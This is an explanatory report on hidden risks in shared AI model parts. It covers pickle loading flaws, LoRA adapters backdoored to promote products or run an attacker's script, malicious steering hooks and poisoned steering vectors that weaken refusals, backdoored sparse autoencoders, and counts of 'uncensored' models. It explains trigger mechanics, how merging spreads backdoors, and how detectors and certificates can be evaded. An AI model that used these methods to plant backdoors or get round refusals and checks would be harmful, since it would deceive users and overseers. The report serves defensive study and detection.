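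Some models are hard to convert because safetensors stores only numbers. A pickle file from flair or YOLO can also contain Python objects that describe how the model's parts fit together. To convert it, someone has to move that information into configuration files or code from which the library can rebuild the model. This is easier for common language models, because Transformers already has the code for their architectures. For other models, the user may have to get the code from the uploader, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that the user then has to trust that code instead.

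People also reintroduce pickle files when they modify a model. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released these models in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions with an extra pickle file containing the training settings.

A format that avoids pickle can still be unsafe. Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops both describe models in JSON, which can't run code by itself. But Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in the two libraries, and each let a malicious file run code. Four were in how the libraries turned the JSON descriptions into Python objects. In the other two, the library opened a file in an older, unsafe format without applying its usual protections or warning the user. The developers have since fixed all six. Safetensors is safer because it can't describe a Python object.

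### Harm that needs no code

None of these defences can detect whether a model's weights will make it behave badly. Kellas and colleagues exclude altered weights from the threats that PickleBall addresses, and DITTO passes any file that only rebuilds a model. Protect AI looks for backdoors, but Nguyen and colleagues describe these as hidden changes to a model's architecture, which a scanner can inspect without determining what the weights do.

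If someone trains an adapter to recommend one company's products and saves it as safetensors, a code scanner will correctly find no code in it, and Hugging Face could label it "Safe".

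## Can an adapter hide harmful behaviour without any code?

An adapter that contains only numbers can make a model give false answers or run harmful commands. It can also hold a backdoor, so the harm appears only with a chosen trigger. Researchers have made such adapters for chat models, agents and image generators. They have also built detectors that score perfectly on adapters from their own laboratories, but there is little reason to expect the same results on a public hub.

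### How numbers can respond to a trigger

An adapter adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's output, where x is the list of activations the layer receives. It multiplies x first by A and then by B. Each row of A gives one number, which measures how strongly x points in a particular direction.

Suppose training has aligned one row of A with a direction that appears in x only when the text contains the trigger. For ordinary text, multiplying that row by x gives a number close to zero, so the matching column of B barely changes the output. When the trigger is present, the number is large, and the column pushes the output towards the attacker's answer. The adapter needs no `if` statement, because multiplying the column by a number close to zero has much the same effect as skipping it.

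In practice, training spreads a backdoor over many rows and layers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) traced one in an adapter for the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. Lelle ran the adapter on 30 prompts containing the trigger and replaced some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%. The same replacement for one of the attention matrices never brought the rate below 47%. The backdoor therefore depended mainly on one part of the model, although Lelle tested only one pair of adapters.

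The safetensors format can't prevent backdoors, because it accepts any set of numbers as valid weights. A backdoored adapter can have the same tensor names, shapes and file size as a clean one.

### Why a user might not notice

The attacker publishes an adapter that does something people want, such as answering medical questions. The description of this skill can be accurate but omit the trigger. A user tries some medical questions, gets good answers and keeps the adapter. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRATK* that people are more willing to try an adapter than a whole model from an unknown maker, because trying an adapter takes almost no effort.

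The trigger can be something users type anyway, as with a poisoned chat template. In 2024 Liu and colleagues trained coding and maths adapters for Llama-2-7B that mentioned Amazon when asked about OpenAI, or gave negative answers about Joe Biden. The attacker can also supply the trigger. Lelle's adapters were meant to detect prompt injection, but anyone who knew the secret phrase could get an attack labelled harmless by adding the phrase to it.

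Testing the advertised skill is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If it appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts, the chance that 500 random test prompts all miss it is

0.9999^500 ≈ 95%

With tests of the same kind, a tester would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger even once, and someone would still have to notice that the reply was wrong.

An attacker can find it hard to keep the adapter's advertised skill intact. According to *JailbreakLoRA*, the useful task and the attack tend to interfere with each other during training. But several experiments have produced adapters in which the interference was too small for a user to notice.

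### What the laboratory attacks achieved

| Study and model | What the trigger caused | Success with the trigger | Behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | A coding adapter mentioned Amazon in answers about OpenAI | 85% | 19.4% on a coding test, against 19.8% for a clean adapter |
| Dong and colleagues, LLaMA-33B | An agent downloaded and ran the attacker's script | Up to 86% | No attempts in response to 100 unrelated commands |
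| Dong and colleagues, ChatGLM2-6B | A medical adapter recommended the attacker's drug | Over 92.5% | The drug appeared in at most 0.4% of ordinary replies |
| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | A security adapter labelled attacks harmless | 100% | 95.7% accuracy, the same as a clean adapter |
| Lyu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | An image adapter drew a different object | 99.8% | Image quality close to that of a clean adapter |

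The agent result comes from *The Philosopher's Stone*, which Dong, Xue and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The trigger was a request to download and install a popular code editor. To imitate real users, the researchers had another model rephrase the request in 100 ways. In response, the agent fetched a script from an address the attacker had chosen and ran it in a terminal. The script was harmless, but real malware would have run the same way.

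The 86% figure is the best result from several versions of the attack. Two other adapters made with the same method succeeded in only 23% and 28% of cases, while a simpler method reached 64%. In a second test, where the attack aimed to make the agent send a phishing email, the simpler method reached 63% and the newer one failed. The highest figure is still relevant because a determined attacker could try many versions and publish only the best.

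Dong and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers to compare ordinary replies from poisoned and clean models. The volunteers could barely tell them apart, and on average slightly preferred the poisoned models' replies.

Most of the models in that study date from 2023, but the simpler method was also highly successful on LLaMA-3, released in 2024. Larger models may be easier to attack. Lelle found that 15 poisoned training examples gave a 96% success rate on the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, compared with 31% on the 1.5-billion-weight version. A smaller adapter offered some protection. With 25 poisoned examples on the smaller model, the attack succeeded 53% of the time with a rank 8 adapter and 100% of the time with rank 16 and rank 32 adapters.

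*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MasqLoRA, an attack on image models. With one MasqLoRA adapter, the model drew a car when asked for "a car" and a cat when asked for "a cool car". Training on poisoned examples alone worked only about 5% of the time, because the model represents the two phrases almost identically. MasqLoRA separates these representations during training, and succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL 1.0.

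A user would notice a cat in place of a car but might not suspect the adapter. The more harmful versions were less reliable. When the researchers trained adapters for artistic styles to produce violent, sexual or other disturbing images in response to a trigger, success rates ranged from 75% to 88%.

### What the model learns as the trigger

A backdoor can respond to phrases that its maker never used in training. Lelle's trigger was a reference to a section of RFC 8472, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle then tested which other phrases triggered the backdoor.

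| Phrase added to the prompt | Success rate, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Success rate, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| Similar references to ISO, NIST and other bodies | 20% | 48% |
| Unrelated rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter learned to respond to "RFC" with any document number, but not to technical citations in general. The Llama adapter instead learned to respond to "per", the first word of the trigger. The table shows only one of the three Llama adapters, and the backdoor was weaker in the other two.

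Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, because the backdoor spreads to phrases that share a particular token. A defender may therefore find the backdoor without guessing the exact trigger. But when Lelle used a longer trigger made mostly of common words, the Qwen adapters responded to close variants of it and almost nothing else.

### How merging can spread a backdoor

Users often combine adapters to get several skills at once. In the simplest case, the changes are added together:

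W' = W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

Suppose ΔW₁ provides a useful skill and ΔW₂ contains a backdoor. ΔW₂ has little effect on ordinary text, so the model keeps the skill. When the trigger appears, ΔW₂ may still be strong enough to control the answer.

Whether a backdoor survives merging depends on how its maker trained the adapter. Dong and colleagues combined poisoned adapters with four existing fine-tunes of LLaMA, each in three sizes. Adapters poisoned by the simplest method succeeded in 0% to 92% of cases, while those designed for merging succeeded in 80% to 100%.

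In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues show that an attacker can train a backdoor once and then merge it into many useful adapters without further training. The merged adapters keep both the backdoor and the useful skill. The attack therefore takes much less effort to repeat, because the attacker can reuse adapters that honest users have uploaded. An honest user could also merge an infected adapter into a new one and publish the result without knowing about the backdoor.

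Image adapters can also keep their backdoors when combined. Lyu and colleagues loaded up to four backdoored object adapters together, and the backdoors' success rate fell only from 99.8% to 91.6%. For style adapters it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and ordinary images matched their descriptions less well. Researchers reported in March 2026 that adapters that look safe individually can weaken a model's refusals when combined. Testing each adapter separately is therefore not enough if the user plans to combine them.

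### Looking for a backdoor by testing phrases

Behavioural probing means running the model with many possible triggers and looking for unusual changes in its answers. Lelle put 21 phrases, one at a time, in front of prompts that the security adapter should have flagged as attacks. For each phrase p, let r(p) be the share of these prompts that the adapter labelled harmless. Lelle's detector uses two numbers:

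average = the mean of r(p) over all the phrases

gap = the highest r(p) − the average

A backdoor that responds to only one phrase produces a large gap, and one that responds to many phrases also raises the average. A clean adapter should score close to zero on both measures.

Lelle tested the detector on 30 poisoned and four clean adapters. Both numbers separated the two groups perfectly, even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list, because other RFC references remained. When the list contained no RFC references, the gap identified 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average identified 26, with no false alarms. The missed adapters had backdoors that worked only some of the time.

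The same cut-off values also worked on small sets of adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They worked less well for the longer trigger. When the list contained nothing similar to that trigger, the gap did not separate poisoned adapters from a clean one. The average clearly identified two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was exactly at the cut-off.

Dong and colleagues had less success with open-ended chat. They assumed a defender knew roughly what kind of request set off the backdoor, but not the exact words. Four language models wrote 600 test prompts, and the attacker's link appeared in at most 3.7% of the replies. The 22 prompts that worked best were similar in meaning to the real trigger, so a search that builds on partial successes might eventually find the trigger.

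Lelle's task was also much easier to check. The adapter gave one of two labels, and the only dangerous mistake was to call an attack harmless. A chat model can go wrong in many ways, and a tester has to decide what counts as suspicious. For image adapters, Lyu and colleagues suggest measuring whether an added word such as "cool" changes the meaning of "car" far more than it does in the base model. They demonstrated this on a backdoored adapter but did not measure how often it gives false alarms.

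### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A detector can also examine the adapter's numbers without running the model, so nobody has to guess the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for changes that are concentrated in a few directions. Each of the r directions in an adapter of rank r has a strength, called a singular value and written σ, with σ₁ the largest. One of their measures is the share of the strongest direction:

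E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

For a rank-16 adapter, E ranges from about 6% when all 16 directions are equally strong to close to 100% when one direction dominates. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response might need only a few strong directions, which would raise E.

The detector calculates this and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices, then combines the 20 results into one score. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per detector. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

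Lelle's weight test is simpler. It measures the size of the adapter's change to each matrix, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates how much these sizes vary across the model. On the 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this variation was higher for every poisoned adapter than for any clean one. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor. The test also caught the poisoned adapters that probing had missed when the list contained no RFC references.

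The findings of the two studies differ on what a backdoor looks like. In Lelle's adapters, measures of concentration in a few directions did little better than guessing, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found them useful. This may be because Lelle's adapters changed seven matrices in every layer, whereas the other study's changed only the attention matrices of a single layer.

### Why the weight test needed recalibrating

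Lelle's weight test stopped working on Qwen 2.5 7B. Its AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 1.0 on the smaller model to about 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried on the larger model reached 0.70.

The main cause was the random numbers used to start training. On the smaller model, poisoning changed the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters. On the larger model, its effect was only about a quarter of that variation, so two clean adapters could differ more from each other than from a poisoned one.

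The right cut-off also depends on the adapter's rank. When Lelle used the rank-16 cut-off on rank-8 adapters, it missed every poisoned one. On rank-32 adapters, the same cut-off flagged every adapter, including the clean ones. A hub can read the rank from `adapter_config.json` and choose a suitable cut-off, but someone first has to train and measure clean adapters of that rank for that base model.

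On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic did little better than guessing, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because even a meaningless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of perfectly separating two groups of three in one direction or the other, and Lelle's method has 19 statistics to choose from.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that the most informative statistic differed between models. To use their detector on another base model, a hub would need a new collection of adapters known to be clean or poisoned.

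### Why a perfect score may not carry over to a hub

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on poisoned adapters with the same two kinds of trigger as those used to train it, and on clean adapters made from datasets also used in its training. The perfect score shows that the detector can recognise new examples of familiar attacks, but it is little evidence of how the detector would perform on unfamiliar attacks, or on clean adapters made with different data and settings.

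Dong and colleagues found that an adapter's singular values did not reveal whether it had a backdoor. Their poisoned adapters had similar singular values, while those of real adapters from Hugging Face varied widely. But clean adapters that the researchers trained with the same settings looked like the poisoned ones, so the difference came from how the adapters were trained.

The number of clean adapters also matters. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate f could still be as high as

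f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 50 clean adapters used to test each of the three detectors, this gives 5.8%. For Lelle's four, it gives 53%. In fact, a clean adapter that Lelle trained for the later experiment with the longer trigger had a gap of 0.031, above the original cut-off of 0.025. It would have been a false alarm.

At a false-positive rate of 5.8%, a scan of the 156,438 adapter repositories in the earlier Hugging Face snapshot would flag about 9,000 clean ones. The true rate may be much lower, but it could also be higher if adapters on the hub differ from those in the test.

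An attacker who knows how a detector works can also try to avoid it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker does not, but note that one might spread the harmful change more evenly. This might weaken the backdoor, but researchers would need to test by how much.

Removing a suspected backdoor is difficult too. Dong and colleagues trained three poisoned adapters further on clean data, for up to twice the original number of steps, and the attacks still worked most of the time. In the 2024 study, Liu and colleagues removed part of a poisoned maths adapter, which cut the rate of Amazon mentions from 92.5% to 35% without lowering its maths score but did not eliminate the backdoor. A user who seriously doubts an adapter would do better to choose another one, and to restrict what an agent can do when it runs any adapter from a stranger.

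### Has anyone used such an adapter in a real attack?

In the studies described here, researchers made all of the backdoored adapters themselves in the laboratory. The studies show that the attack is possible, but they can't show how often anyone has tried it. The malicious `test-lora-weights` adapters found on Hugging Face in 2026 used pickle files to run code, so they aren't examples of this attack.

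Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face about their findings and, on its advice, checked huntr, a site where people report security flaws in AI software. They found no reports of backdoored adapters. This is only slightly reassuring, because they checked before the paper appeared in February 2025, and a victim would have had to notice the behaviour and trace it to the adapter to report it.

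## Can a steering vector or saved hook change a model unnoticed?

A steering vector can weaken a model's refusals while still working as described. A saved hook can do more, because it may contain code that acts only under certain conditions. Researchers have shown both in the laboratory, on models with at most 14 billion weights. The tools that load these files barely check them.

### How steering works

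While the model runs, the user's software replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, explain that a positive α strengthens the property that v represents, and a negative α suppresses it. One of their examples is a vector for happiness. When they used it on a model and asked for a message to comfort someone whose dog had died, the reply described the loss as "a very special and joyful occasion".

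The vector usually comes from example texts. Its maker writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", an example from Willison's *control vectors*. The maker then runs the model on all the prompts and records the activations at one layer. In the simplest method, v is the difference between two averages:

v = average h for texts with the property − average h for texts without it

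Twenty pairs can be enough, so making a vector takes far less work than training an adapter.

If the steering strength α is too small, nothing visible happens, and if it is too large, the answers get worse. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found that strong steering consistently made a model's summaries repetitive and added false statements. A person who shares a vector therefore often recommends a strength, and most users will probably accept it.

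### Sharing numbers and sharing code

Most models have no built-in place for a steering vector, so the user's software has to change the computation while the model runs. In PyTorch it can do this with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls each time a layer runs. The hook receives the layer's output h and returns h'. The simplest hook adds the scaled steering vector αv every time, but a hook is ordinary code, so it can also add the vector only in certain conversations or read files on the user's computer.

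Someone sharing a steering method can publish only the numbers and let the recipient's software supply the function. Such a file can't contain a condition, because the software adds the same αv whatever the user asks. If the function is shared too, as a Python script or as an object saved with cloudpickle (an extension of pickle that can store a function's code), the recipient has to run a stranger's code.

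People share steering vectors both as data files and alongside code that applies them. A Hugging Face (2024) page offers ready-made vectors for creative writing, in GGUF format, that make stories darker, more descriptive or fuller of dialogue, along with the example texts used to make them. To use one, llama.cpp users add the option `--control-vector` and the file's name to the command. According to the Debian manual page for llama.cpp, they can repeat the option to combine several vectors. The program includes a tool for making vectors, *cvector-generator*, and according to its release notes, its developers have added support for control vectors to the models that still lacked it. Another Hugging Face repository, llmixer's *ExllamaV2-Control-Vectors*, contains a Python script that applies such vectors in a different program, so its users also run the uploader's code.

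Xu and colleagues provide vectors for eight kinds of use, including control over refusals. However, *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the sharing of steering vectors as still small compared with the sharing of models. At least for now, an attacker would reach more victims with a fake model or adapter.

### An audit of eight steering libraries

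*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries. None checked a signature or a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) before loading a vector, so they would not detect if someone had replaced the file with a malicious one.

All eight libraries also let a hook read and change the activations at any layer. This is hard to avoid, since steering works by changing activations, but none of the libraries limited the size of the change or watched for unusual ones. All except llama.cpp could also access the user's files.

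The audit is less clear about which libraries can run code when they open a file.

| Library | File format | Can loading run code, according to the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | Pickle (`.pt`) | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle or cloudpickle | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch `.pt` | No |
| repeng | GGUF | No |
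| llama.cpp | GGUF | No |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No |

Yan and colleagues write that the four "pickle-based" libraries allow code to run when they load a file, but their table lists pickle for only three. It lists the fourth, EasySteer, under GGUF and JSON. Neither format contains instructions to call functions, and Yan and colleagues don't explain how EasySteer would run code from such a file. EasySteer may also load another kind of file, or the entry may be a mistake.

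The `.pt` files in rotalabs-steer are probably pickle, but the audit doesn't cover whether the library opens them in PyTorch's restricted mode, and it gives no version numbers. The evidence is reasonably good for three of the eight. Settling the other two, EasySteer and rotalabs-steer, would require reading their code.

### A safety tool that promotes brands

Yan and colleagues also built a malicious steering tool, advertised as making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. It did so, but its hook contained two vectors, one for refusing and one for promoting a brand. The hook measured the model's activations to estimate whether the user was asking for consumer advice. If so, it added the brand vector, and if not, the refusal vector.

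The researchers tested the tool with six brands, including Coca-Cola, Nike and Tesla, on five models. They counted how many answers to neutral consumer questions mentioned the brand, and how many harmful requests the model refused. The brand figures below are averages over all six.

| Model | Brand mentions, without → with the tool | Refusals, without → with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% → 81% | 74% → 100% |
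| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% → 94% | 84% → 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% → 81% | 16% → 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37% → 75% | 96% → 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36% → 77% | 92% → 96% |

The paper's headline success rate of "up to 97.8%" is for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B. It overstates the tool's effect, because that model mentioned Coca-Cola in 27% of its answers without steering. (The detailed results include a higher figure, 100% for Nike on the same model.) Across all 30 combinations of brand and model, mentions rose from 33% to 82%. That is still a large change, and a user who installed the tool for its refusals would have little reason to look for it.

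The attack worked well because the hook could switch between vectors. When the researchers instead added a refusal vector and a brand vector together, with no switch, the model refused only 56% to 68% of harmful requests, so anyone who tested the advertised feature would have been disappointed. A llama.cpp control vector can't contain such a switch. This attack therefore needs a tool that loads the uploader's hook, and users avoid it by accepting only vector files that contain plain numbers.

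Yan and colleagues claim that their defence, Scrubbing, which is meant to suppress abnormal changes to activations while the model runs, reduced the attack's success by 80%. The paper doesn't support this figure. It appears in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, but the evaluation contains no results for Scrubbing, and no section explains the method in enough detail to repeat it. It is also unclear whether success fell by 80 percentage points or by four fifths.

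### Poisoned example texts

Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed in June 2026 that a plain vector can be harmful too. They changed the texts used to calculate the vector but kept the calculation method the same.

The attack depends on a direction in a model's activations that earlier research had found to be closely linked to refusing. Moving the activations along it makes refusals more or less likely, depending on which way they are moved. An ordinary vector, such as one for writing in Spanish, is almost at right angles to this direction, so adding it has little effect on refusals. The researchers replaced words in the example texts, mostly with near-synonyms such as "concise" for "short", until the resulting vector pointed partly towards fewer refusals.

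They changed only 4% to 6% of the tokens. For a vector that makes Llama-3.1-8B write in lower case, the cosine between the vector and the direction of fewer refusals rose from 0.007 to 0.48. (A cosine of 0 means that two directions are at right angles, and 1 means that they are the same.) The push along that direction is

α × length of v × cosine

so with the same α and a vector of similar length, the poisoned version pushed the model roughly 70 times as far towards compliance.

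The researchers tested four harmless properties (Spanish, French, lower case and bold text) on both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, depending on the property and model. These rates were 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with clean vectors at the same strength. The largest rise was for the lower-case vector on Llama, from 4% to 55%.

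The vectors still did their advertised job. The share of harmless answers with the promised property changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the two largest changes were improvements. The lower-case vector for Gemma would have made a careful user suspicious because even the clean version worked only 14% of the time.

When Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read all 960 poisoned texts and flag anything harmful or tampered with, it flagged only 17. Eleven of those were versions of one sentence about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the replacement for "refrigerator" happened to sound alarming. The other poisoned texts mostly looked like ordinary paraphrases, although a few contained odd changes such as "receipt" for "recipe".

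### Why recomputing the vector did not expose the problem

A cautious user might ask for proof that a vector came from the published texts. In the attack that Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe, the uploader provides this proof. The download contains the texts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the user can check by recalculating the vector from the texts.

The check succeeds because the uploader described the calculation truthfully, and anyone who repeats it with the poisoned texts will get the same poisoned vector. A mismatch would reveal that someone had swapped the vector after the calculation, but here someone changed the texts beforehand. The certificate can't show whether the texts themselves are trustworthy. If the user had a trusted copy of the original texts, comparing the two would have revealed the changes.

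Testing the model on harmful requests would also have worked. Even if a poisoned vector makes a model comply with only 20% of them, the chance that it refuses 20 such requests in a row is

0.8^20 ≈ 1%

if the results are independent. A tester would have to compare the result with the same model without the vector, since models sometimes comply anyway. But this is far easier than finding a backdoor in an adapter, which may respond to only one phrase in many thousands. The difficulty is that someone who downloads a vector for Spanish has no obvious reason to test refusals.

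### Removing the harmful part

A user who knows the refusal direction can remove it from a suspicious vector before using it. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

v_safe = v − (v · r)r

where v · r measures how far v points along r. What remains is at right angles to r. In the tests by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, this closed on average 82% of the gap between the poisoned and the clean vectors. The advertised property changed by no more than 9 points.

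The study also considered an attacker who expects such a check and keeps the poisoned vector's cosine with r low. On the lower-case vector for Llama, the study's most successful attack, this attacker regained at most 9% of the lost effect. This is encouraging, but it covers only one combination of vector and model, and neither model in the study had more than 8 billion weights. The defence also requires each user, or the hub on their behalf, to estimate the refusal direction for the exact model in use. None of the eight libraries in the October audit checked what a vector does to the model.

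### When nobody intends any harm

Steering can weaken refusals without an attacker. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, March 2026) tested ordinary vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination on six models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. The tests used 100 harmful requests, with and without a simple jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

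Steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points without a jailbreak, but with one the changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. One of the worst cases was a vector for self-awareness on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The model gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests without steering, 42% with the vector, and 80% with both the vector and a simple jailbreak.

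A vector's name doesn't reliably predict its effect. A vector for sycophancy made the models more compliant, as expected, but one for coordinating with other AIs made them safer. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also reduced harmful answers, by making the models refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

The angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. It explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected one type of jailbreak in each of the five models with 7 billion weights or more, but almost none of it in the smallest model.

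When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from these vectors, the effect on safety fell by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore what the calculation removed. Either could explain why the same step worked so much better against the poisoned vectors. Aidakhmetov and colleagues had built those to point along one direction, so removing it took away most of the harm. Ordinary vectors affect refusals in more complicated ways. The angle is therefore a useful warning sign, but a vector without its refusal component isn't necessarily safe.

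A vector that reduces refusals may well come from an honest uploader who never tested for that effect. The user faces the same risk whether or not the uploader meant harm, so for anyone looking for malicious vectors on a hub, testing the steered model's behaviour is more useful than investigating the uploader's intentions.

### Backdoored sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to steer a model more precisely sometimes insert a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as a combination of features. Each feature ideally stands for a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at once. The network has two halves:

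z = E(h)

ĥ = D(z)

The encoder E turns the activations h into a list of features z, and the decoder D turns z back into ĥ, an approximation of h. The user can strengthen or weaken a feature before decoding. The rest of the model then uses ĥ instead of h, so whoever made the decoder has some control over everything the model computes after that point.

In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed only the decoders of published autoencoders for three models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights, to try to make the models add a harmless line printing "Hello World" to any program they wrote. They repeated the attack at all 94 layers for which they had an autoencoder and tested each one on 139 programming tasks. The median success rate was 92% for Gemma 3 and 88% for both Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. With the original autoencoders, the models never added the line.

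A user who inspected the features would have seen nothing wrong, because the unchanged encoder produced the same features for the same activations. Standard quality tests also showed mostly small differences. The clearest exception was one Qwen3 layer, where a measure of how well the model still predicts text fell from 77% to 60%.

Ahlers and colleagues also tried to make the backdoor depend on a trigger. The model was supposed to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and leave it out when the year was 2023. This was much less reliable. The median share of tasks with the right behaviour in both years was 9% to 14%, depending on the model, but at one layer of Gemma 3 the share reached 98.6%. An attacker can choose which layer to publish an autoencoder for, so the best result is a better guide to the danger than the median.

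This kind of attack would probably have fairly few victims, because some autoencoders damage a model so badly that nobody would leave them in a working product. The original Llama autoencoder reduced the median share of programming tasks the model solved from 68% to 20%. A researcher studying the model could still draw false conclusions from a tampered autoencoder. Ahlers and colleagues recommend comparing the model's answers with and without the autoencoder, and with a trusted copy where one exists, while varying details such as the date in the prompt. They have not yet tested how well this works.

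## How often has safety training been removed, and do the labels say so?

By March 2026, uploaders had published about 3,500 language models on Hugging Face after deliberately removing their safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Other accounts had added thousands of repackaged copies. Researchers found these models mainly by searching for words such as "uncensored", so the figures mostly cover models whose uploaders announced the change. No comparable count exists for models whose safety training someone weakened without mentioning it, and most cards for modified models contain nothing about safety.

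### Three ways a model can lose its refusals

The usual methods of removing safety training are abliteration, which edits the weights directly, and fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies. Some uploaders also merge a model with one that already lacks refusals. None of these methods needs a large budget. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

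Many uploaders state in the model's name or card that safety training has been removed, because their users are looking for such models. This label can be accurate even if the file is dangerous in another way, as with the "uncensored" GGUF models that contained malware.

An uploader can also weaken a model's refusals on purpose and leave this out of the description, as researchers have done with adapters and steering vectors. Finally, someone who fine-tunes a model for programming or medicine may weaken its refusals by accident, and won't know to mention this on the model card if they never test for it.

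### How many models carry the label?

Published counts of models with safety training removed range from about 6,000 to over 15,000. Sokhansanj collected 8,608 repositories up to September 2025. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The AI security company 10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). An open online catalogue lists more than 15,000. The table also includes Stokel-Walker's July count of tagged models.

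| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | Text-generating models with any of about 18 search terms in the name, tags or card | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original models, compressed copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |
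| Open catalogue | Updated hourly | Abliterated models, with every repackaged copy | Over 15,000 |

Part of the difference comes from the search terms. Sokhansanj's search included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", and a model made for role-play may refuse harmful requests as often as the original. 10a Labs had each of its 17,727 search results classified by GPT-5, which rejected 30% as false matches. Nobody checked these decisions by hand, so the remaining 12,360 probably still include some false matches.

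Only 3,471 of the repositories that 10a Labs found were original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, and the rest were merges and datasets. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest account runs a partly automated service that takes requests from users.

The best estimate of how many different uncensored models exist is 3,471, but that number is already out of date. Uploaders published about 89 original models a month until late 2025, when a free tool called Heretic automated abliteration. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. If that rate has continued, the total has nearly doubled since March.

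These models are a small part of the hub. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted were about 0.4% of the more than two million on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their share among chat models must be higher than 0.4%, because many repositories on the hub contain other kinds of model.

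### Do "uncensored" models really comply?

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, covering subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and violence. Nearly all the requests made no attempt to trick the model. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

GPT-5 graded the answers. In 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied, so grading errors can't explain the gap.

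The figure for unmodified models is less certain because there were only five of them. One, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests also tested whether models followed Chinese rules on subjects such as social stability, where there is less reason for a model built for another country to refuse.

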